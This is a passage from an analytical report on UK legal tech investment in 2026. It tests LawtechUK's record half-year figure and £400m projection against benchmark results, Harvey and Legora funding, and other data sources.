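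All four AI products beat the lawyers and finished within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025). One of them, ChatGPT, was not designed for legal work. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the products struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions or needed a specific citation.

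The Vals test is the clearest evidence that general AI can match legal products, but the strongest specialists were missing from it. At least one major vendor took part and then refused to let Vals publish its results, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The test therefore can't show whether a large private database gives a product an advantage. OpenAI has since replaced the version of ChatGPT that Vals tested with much more capable ones.

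By October 2026 the best general models had almost identical scores on LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, followed by the newer Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. A Google model from February came fourth, so eight months of rapid progress had barely changed the top scores. The test is probably now too easy, or has too many doubtful answers, to separate good models. The leaderboard ranks only general models, so it doesn't show what a legal product adds to them.

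OpenAI reported in November that its updated Astra for Law came first on Harvey LAB-AA, a test covering 24 areas of law. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) also places it among the best at legal research and writing briefs. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and ranking first doesn't show how often the system is wrong.

Astra for Law supports Blacklaws' point that specialist knowledge matters, because OpenAI evidently decided that even its most powerful model needed legal sources and specialist instructions. But OpenAI supplied that knowledge itself, so a legal start-up may not be the one to profit from it.

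Thomson Reuters also tests its own product, CoCounsel. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how experienced lawyers reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander, who works for Thomson Reuters, argues that a high score means little if the tasks don't resemble real legal work. That is a fair criticism of question-and-answer tests, but a company that chooses the tasks for its own product can't give buyers an independent comparison.

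General models are still weak on the local knowledge consumers need. Vals and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first source of help for people with civil legal problems. The models explained the law better than they directed people to local services, and met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for local referrals, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). A company that keeps an accurate list of local advice centres could do better with an ordinary database.

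The only comparison of Harvey with a newer general model is much less reliable. An anonymous post in Legally India's *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also since superseded, scored 39.2% on a Singapore benchmark and Harvey scored 7.8%. The gap is weak evidence without details of the questions and how Harvey was set up.

Overall, the tests support the view that general AI can take over routine legal research. They are much weaker evidence about UK start-ups, because none covered software from Orbital, Lawhive or Wordsmith, and the two Vals reports with lawyer baselines drew on American law firms. A useful British test would give a general model and Orbital's software the same 100 property titles and count the covenants each missed.

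### Harvey and Legora

Besides AI developers, UK companies face much richer specialist rivals. Harvey, founded in 2022, and Legora, founded in Stockholm in 2023, sell AI software for research, document review and drafting to law firms and in-house teams. The table converts their 2026 funding rounds at roughly the exchange rate of Wordsmith's deal.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Money raised | Valuation |
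|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Legora | $550m (£410m) | $5.55bn |
| 25 March | Harvey | $200m (£150m) | $11bn |
| 30 April | Legora (extension) | $50m (£37m) | $5.6bn |
| 9 September | Harvey | $550m (£410m) | $15.5bn |
| 21 October | Legora | $550m (£410m) | $8.8bn |

Legora's *$550M Series D* (2026) announces the March round, which was 1.8 times the UK's record half-year total and slightly larger than the £400m that LawtechUK projects for all UK companies in 2026. Nvidia and Atlassian joined the April extension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, Atlassian Invest in AI Legal Tech Startup Legora* (2026). *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a separate $550m round in October and annual recurring revenue of more than $200m.

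Harvey (2026) said in March that it had 1,300 customers. By September it had more than 3,000 and over $400m in recurring revenue, according to Ambrogi's *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (2026). In the first half of the year alone, the two companies raised $800m, about 2.6 times as much as all UK legal tech companies together.

Investors valued Harvey at up to 39 times its recurring revenue and Legora at up to 44 times, about twice the multiple for Lawhive. This is partly because software has higher margins than legal work. The valuations also depend on years of fast growth, so these companies have more to lose than most if AI developers take their customers.

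The £227m excludes this money because LawtechUK counts only companies founded in the UK. It also excludes all companies' sales, British or foreign, because it measures only what they raise from investors. Legora has a London office, and its customers include Linklaters and Bird & Bird. Harvey's include HSBC and DLA Piper International. The £227m is therefore a poor guide to how much British lawyers spend on technology or which companies are winning their business.

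Harvey and Legora's March rounds made up almost a third of the $2.34bn in worldwide legal tech funding that Artificial Lawyer counted for the first quarter. Orbital, Lawhive and Summize raised $170m in the same quarter, about 7% of the total. Law360's *Legal Tech Funding Climbs In 2026 Despite Fewer Deals* found that worldwide funding rose in the first half of the year while the number of deals fell, as in the UK.

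Funding passed $1bn again in the third quarter, and Harvey's September round was about half of that. Investors were moving from legal research to AI that carries out work, according to Law360's *Legal Tech Investors Are Moving Beyond AI Research*. The shift makes sense after the October 2025 test, in which ChatGPT did legal research about as well as products built for the task.

### What law firms are spending

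British law firms want AI, but there is little good evidence of how much they pay for it. The accountancy firm Crowe surveyed 39 law firms with turnovers from £1.7m to £69m and found that 79% had committed specific funds to AI. *SME firms focus on profit over turnover amid AI spending* (Rose, 2026) reports the results but not the amounts. Revenue at these firms grew by 11–12%, so many can probably afford to experiment, although rising staff costs are squeezing their profits.

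Lawyers have started using AI faster than their firms have made it part of how they operate. LexisNexis found that 61% of UK lawyers used AI at work, up from around one in ten in 2023, but fewer than one in five called it "fully embedded" in their firm's strategy and operations, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Record investment in legal tech and artificial intelligence solutions*. LexisNexis sells legal AI, so it has an interest in showing that lawyers want it. The 61% could also include lawyers who only occasionally ask a chatbot to improve an email.

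UK start-ups may have their best chance against Harvey and Legora among small firms. Legora has more than 2,400 customers, according to Move the Needle's *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms* (2026), so they pay an average of about $83,000 (£62,000) a year. That would be 3.6% of turnover for the smallest firm in Crowe's survey, a lot for one piece of software. But a small firm that can't afford Legora can buy a few Claude or ChatGPT subscriptions, and a start-up's product would have to be clearly better than those.

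## How far the record and the £400m projection can be trusted

The £227m depends on which companies LawtechUK counts. LawtechUK built its Ecosystem Tracker from existing lists of legal tech companies, using data it collected in May and September 2023, according to its note on methods (LawtechUK, 2023). Its staff removed companies that didn't qualify and sorted the rest using the Oxford Venture Ecosystem Taxonomy. LawtechUK reviews the database every quarter, using its data sources and forms that companies send in.

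The Tracker lists 429 companies, including foreign ones such as Actionstep and Agiloft, but its investment totals cover only companies founded in the UK. The first Tracker report listed 254 UK-founded companies, according to Startups Magazine's *The LawtechUK Report Maps the UK's Legal Success Story*, and by the end of 2025 there were 315. Some of the additions may be older companies that LawtechUK had missed. Adding them would also add their past funding to the all-time totals, so those totals aren't strictly comparable between editions of the Tracker.

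LawtechUK's rule would include £50m raised by a company that started in Leeds and moved its headquarters to New York, but exclude £50m raised by one that started in Paris and moved to London, even if the Paris company now employed more people in Britain.

The excluded companies have probably raised much more than the included ones. Barclays says more than 350 UK-based legal tech companies attracted over £5.5bn "in 2023". Christina Blacklaws, LawtechUK's chair, wrote in the Law Society of Scotland's journal that UK legal tech received £1.38bn that year. Neither can be an annual figure, because LawtechUK's results imply only about £127m for 2023. Both look like running totals, the larger for every company on the Tracker and the smaller for the UK-founded ones. If so, about 100 foreign-founded companies had raised three-quarters of the money.

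### Annual totals since 2017

LawtechUK's recent annual figures rise steadily. Turner, in *UK Lawtech Sector Hits £1.7BN in Total Investment*, gives £139.6m for 2024, an increase of nearly 10%, which implies about £127m for 2023. The total for 2025 was £188.8m. UK-founded lawtech companies raised £1.7bn between 1990 and the end of 2024, so more than £1.4bn of that came before 2023, and a claim to a record has to take that earlier money into account.

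The figures in the earliest series, from Thomson Reuters and Legal Geek, are all far below £227m. Thomson Reuters' *Investment in UK’s Legaltech Sector More than Doubled to £61m in 2018* (2019) gives £22m for 2017, £61m for 2018 and at least £62m for the first nine months of 2019. The Law Gazette reported £5.8m for 2015 from the same study.

The best source for 2020 is a LawtechUK report (2021) on the future of the industry, based on research by the consultancy Frontier Economics. It gives investment of £24m in 2017 and average growth of 101% a year from then to 2020. Doubling £24m three times gives £192m. One line in the report's summary describes the 101% as growth over the whole three years, which would give only £48m, but the report's forecast of £2.2bn in 2026, after growth of 50% a year, supports the higher figure. Working back six years from that forecast gives about £193m for 2020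 (£2.2bn ÷ 1.5⁶).

That is slightly more than the "record" £188.8m of 2025. But *Technology and Innovation in Legal Services* (Sako and Parnham, 2021), an Oxford University study for the solicitors' regulator, put UK funding below $200m in every year before 2021, or less than about £155m in 2020. It counted 104 UK start-ups founded since 2008, a narrower group than LawtechUK's, which may explain the difference.

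### The missing years, 2021 and 2022

The strongest reason to doubt the record is investment in 2021 and 2022, for which LawtechUK's published figures include no annual totals. Its 2021 report put all private investment to date at £674m, apparently up to the end of 2020, and its later total implies about £1.43bn by the end of 2022. The difference is about £760m over two years, an average of £380m a year. That is twice the 2025 total and nearly as much as LawtechUK now projects for 2026.

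The £760m is probably far too high, because the two totals may not cover the same companies. If a company raised £40m in 2018 but LawtechUK didn't add it until 2023, the £40m would be in the later total but not in the £674m, so subtracting one from the other would wrongly date the investment to 2021 or 2022. Early estimates also varied widely. Tech Nation, which then ran LawtechUK, put the all-time total at £290m in December 2020, according to Sako and Parnham. Seven months later, LawtechUK's figure was more than twice as high.

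Beauhurst, which collects data on private companies, provides an independent check. *Top 100 Lawtech Companies in the UK* (Ruaah, 2026) reports that Beauhurst has found £1.42bn of investment in total in companies with UK headquarters, wherever they started, 71% of it since the start of 2020. Subtracting 2024, 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 leaves about £460m for 2020 to 2023, an average of £115m a year. Beauhurst also treats 2024, at £159m, as a record apart from an unusual spike in 2017, so none of those four years can have been higher.

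There was certainly a boom in 2021, though. Sako and Parnham, who published in July that year, found that UK start-ups had already raised more than $200m (about £145m) in 2021, more than LawtechUK counted for all of 2024. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal Tech Funding Hit £2.5 BN in 2021* (2022) reports that the investment bank Raymond James considered 2021 the busiest year ever for legal tech and new kinds of law business. The £2.5bn in the title can't be for the UK alone, since it exceeds everything UK-founded companies had raised since 1990.

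| Period | LawtechUK | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £24m | £22m (Thomson Reuters), £263m (Beauhurst) |
| 2018 | – | £61m (Thomson Reuters) |
| 2019 | – | At least £62m in nine months (Thomson Reuters) |
| 2020 | About £193m (implied) | Under $200m (Sako and Parnham) |
| 2021 and 2022 | About £760m in total (implied, doubtful) | Over $200m by July 2021 (Sako and Parnham) |
| 2023 | About £127m (implied) | – |
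| 2024 | £139.6m | £159m (Beauhurst) |
| 2025 | £188.8m | £301m (Beauhurst) |
| 2026 | £227m in six months | £88.5m in three months (Beauhurst) |

The three figures for 2017 show how much the definition of legal tech matters. Beauhurst's £263m comes largely from RWS, a provider of translation, content management and intellectual property services that has raised £225m over its lifetime. LawtechUK's £24m evidently excludes RWS.

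The £227m is a record for the period since 2023, for which LawtechUK has comparable figures. It also exceeds the total for every full year from 2017 to 2020, except on Beauhurst's broader definition. A bigger half-year in 2021 or 2022 is possible but looks unlikely given Beauhurst's data. The claim that 2025 as a whole was a record is less secure, because that year's total may have been slightly below 2020's. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, which makes later years look stronger by comparison.

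The record may also depend on how rounds are dated. Beauhurst found £88.5m in the first quarter of 2026, although Orbital, Lawhive and Summize alone announced about £125m. It may date some rounds by when the company issued the shares rather than by when it announced the deal. Orbital and Summize announced their rounds in late January. If both had closed in December, about £81m would belong in 2025, raising that year's total to £270m and reducing the first half of 2026 to £146m. That would still be a good half-year, but it would no longer beat the whole of 2025.

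### The missing £30m in 2025

LawtechUK's half-year figures for 2025 don't add up to its annual total. The Bristol Law Society gives £116.6m for the first half, and Szaniszlo gives £42m for the second. Together they make £158.6m, £30.2m less than the annual total of £188.8m.

A misprint is unlikely because the average deal size reported for each half matches that half's total. The 27 companies in the first half and 20 in the second also add up to the 47 that Legal Futures reported for the year. LawtechUK therefore doesn't seem to have added any companies to the count, whatever it added to the investment total.

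LawtechUK may have revised its first-half total upwards, because its original figure for London was too small to include the £82m that Luminance and Definely raised. Beauhurst places Luminance in the East of England, which would explain the low London figure. But Definely has raised only £31.8m in its history, so Luminance must have raised at least £50m of the £82m. Adding Wordsmith's £19m would bring the total outside London to at least £69m, and LawtechUK found only about £55m there. Wherever LawtechUK counted Luminance, its original first-half total looks at least £14m too low.

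Lawhive's Series A of December 2024 would fit the gap more closely. It was worth about £30m, which is too large to have been included in LawtechUK's consumer total for that year. If LawtechUK missed the round in both half-year reports and then added it to the annual total for 2025, that would explain the £30m. But Lawhive should then have been the 48th company.

The same objection applies to a large round that closed at the very end of 2025, after LawtechUK had calculated the second-half figure. None of these explanations has been confirmed, and the correct one may be a combination of two.

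### The extra £16m in 2026

The second mismatch is that Hilborne reported £156m for Orbital, Lawhive and Wordsmith, £16m more than the £140m they announced. LawtechUK may have entered a $60m round as £60m.

LawtechUK seems to have recorded Wordsmith's round correctly, so the extra money must come from Orbital's or Lawhive's round. The shares by product type don't show which. Conveyancing and real estate received just over £60m and consumer companies about £64m, so either category could contain a £60m entry and little else.

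The other possible explanation is unannounced investment, but Beauhurst's data count against this for Lawhive. Beauhurst puts Lawhive's total funding at £86.1m, and the company's announced seed, Series A and Series B rounds add up to about £83.5m. The difference of about £2.6m could be earlier funding, but it is too small to include another £16m. Orbital may still have raised more after its announcement.

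If LawtechUK made a currency error, the correct total for the half-year is about £211m. The table shows how much the growth figure depends on this possible error and on the missing £30m in 2025.

| Compared with | Growth if the 2026 half-year total is £227m | Growth if it is £211m |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025, at the published £188.8m | 20% | 12% |
| All of 2025, at £158.6m (the sum of the halves) | 43% | 33% |
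| First half of 2025, at the published £116.6m | 95% | 81% |
| First half of 2025, at £146.8m (with the missing £30m) | 55% | 44% |

Investment grew in every case, and the total for the first half of 2026 was still higher than for all of 2025. The size of the increase in 2025 is less certain. LawtechUK reported 35% growth, but the figures for the two halves of 2025 add up to only 14% more than the 2024 total.

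LawtechUK's breakdown by product type is less reliable than its totals. Turner reported that companies working on documents and contracts secured almost £20m in 2024, but the 2026 Snapshot gives the category 67% of that year's investment, or about £94m. The consumer share for 2024 also differs, at 14% in Turner's article and 8% in the Snapshot. LawtechUK may have moved a few large companies from one category to another. The apparent fall in the documents and contracts share, from 67% to 47%, could therefore be a rise on the original figures.

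### What £400m would require

LawtechUK said the market was on track to pass £400m if current investment levels continued. Law360 made the stronger claim that this was likely. Doubling £227m gives £454m, so the projection leaves room for a modest slowdown. To reach £400m, companies would have to raise £173m in the second half, 76% of the first-half total.

In 2025, investment in the second half was 36% of the first-half total. Even if all of the missing £30m belonged in the second half, the figure would be 62%. The table applies these ratios to 2026.

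| Assumption | Second half of 2026 | Full year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment matches the first half | £227m | £454m |
| Investment just reaches LawtechUK's projection | £173m | £400m |
| 2025's pattern, with the missing £30m in its second half | £141m | £368m |
| 2025's pattern, using the published halves | £82m | £309m |
| 2025's pattern, with the missing £30m in its first half | £65m | £292m |

One year is very little evidence of a seasonal pattern. With so few deals, the total depends mostly on whether two or three companies happen to close a large round before the end of December. The 13 smallest deals of the first half raised about £34m. If small deals raised the same amount in the second half, reaching £400m would require another £139m from large rounds, or nearly three rounds the size of Wordsmith's.

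If the first-half total should have been £211m, the second half would have to bring in £189m.

### Deals since July

The following are the main known UK deals of the second half so far.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Money raised | Counts towards LawtechUK's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Wordsmith (extension) | $14m (about £10m) | Almost certainly |
| September | A managed legal services business in Newcastle | Not included here | Doubtful |
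| November | Alecto | £15m | Probably |

*Investor boost for Newcastle managed legal services provider* (Hilborne, 2026) describes the September investment. The business grew out of the Newcastle operations of Carillion and Clifford Chance. Managed legal services businesses usually take over routine work from a company or law firm, so LawtechUK may regard this one as a service business rather than legal tech.

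Wordsmith and Alecto raised about £25m together, less than 15% of the £173m needed in the second half to reach £400m. With under four weeks of the year left, about £148m has to come from other deals. Some of those deals have probably already happened unnoticed, because small rounds often attract little attention. But if small deals raised £34m, as they did in the first half, the year's total would still be only about £286m. A single round could make up the remaining £114m (about $150m), but it would be more than twice the size of any UK deal in the first half.

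Law360 found that a handful of companies took an outsized share of legal tech investment in the third quarter. Harvey and Legora, the largest recipients since September, don't count towards the UK total.

Alecto is a law firm, but LawtechUK counted Lawhive, so it should count Alecto too. Will Rice, who built the mortgage lender Gen H, founded Alecto in September 2025 and bought Gen H's legal business for £326,558. Alecto's software reads and checks documents and chases progress on a house move, while a conveyancer makes the important decisions. The new investors include the law firm Mishcon de Reya and the venture capital firm Firstminute Capital. Alecto plans to use the money to expand into other areas of consumer law and other countries.

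Alecto has grown from three employees in January to 85 and reports £6m in annualised revenue, which would mean 250 clients a month if each paid £2,000. Rose found much less activity in HM Land Registry's statistics. In October Alecto made 23 applications concerning registered land, compared with 10,396 by ONP Solicitors. Applications come after a purchase is complete, so they lag behind new business, and a conveyancer acting for a seller doesn't normally make one. Even so, the gap is hard to explain by timing alone. The £15m reflects investors' expectations of Alecto more than its work so far.

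### How earlier forecasts turned out

LawtechUK's projection for 2026 resembles the one for 2025, which fell short. After the first half of 2025, LawtechUK said the sector was "on track for strong year-on-year growth if the pace continues", according to Legal Futures. Solicitor News' *UK legal tech booms* (2025) reported that the year's total should pass £200m at that pace. To reach £200m, the second half had to bring in about 72% as much as the first, close to the 76% needed to reach £400m this year. The published total for 2025 was £11m below £200m, and the sum of the two halves was £41m below. LawtechUK was right that investment would grow over 2024, though perhaps not about how strong the growth would be.

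The older forecast was much less accurate. In 2021 LawtechUK suggested that investment could reach between £1.6bn and £2.2bn a year by 2026. Even £400m would be only a quarter of the lower figure. The range also doesn't match the growth rate LawtechUK gave for its middle scenario. Growth of 30% a year from £193m gives only about £930m in 2026, well below £1.6bn.

The forecast was understandable when it was made during a boom, but LawtechUK repeated it later, when there was already good evidence against it. The Law Gazette reported that the first Tracker report, expected in early 2024, described the sector as on track for £2.2bn a year by 2026. Investment in 2023 had been about £127m, so reaching that figure would have required growth of almost 160% a year for three years. LawtechUK, whose job includes promoting the industry, had also presented the top of a range of possible outcomes as what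 the sector was on track to achieve.

LawtechUK had already reported "early signs of consolidation" in 2021, before it claimed that the market looks mature "for the first time". It thought these signs pointed to a maturing market because fewer new companies were starting and existing ones were growing or being bought. The 2021 report listed a $55m round by ContractPod, a London contract software company, which was nearly as large in dollars as Orbital's or Lawhive's in 2026.

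The lowest growth rate in the 2021 report was more realistic. The report projected growth of 10% to 50% a year, but LawtechUK gave totals only for the faster scenarios. At 10% a year, £193m would grow to about £342m in 2026, between the £309m and £368m that 2025's pattern suggests.
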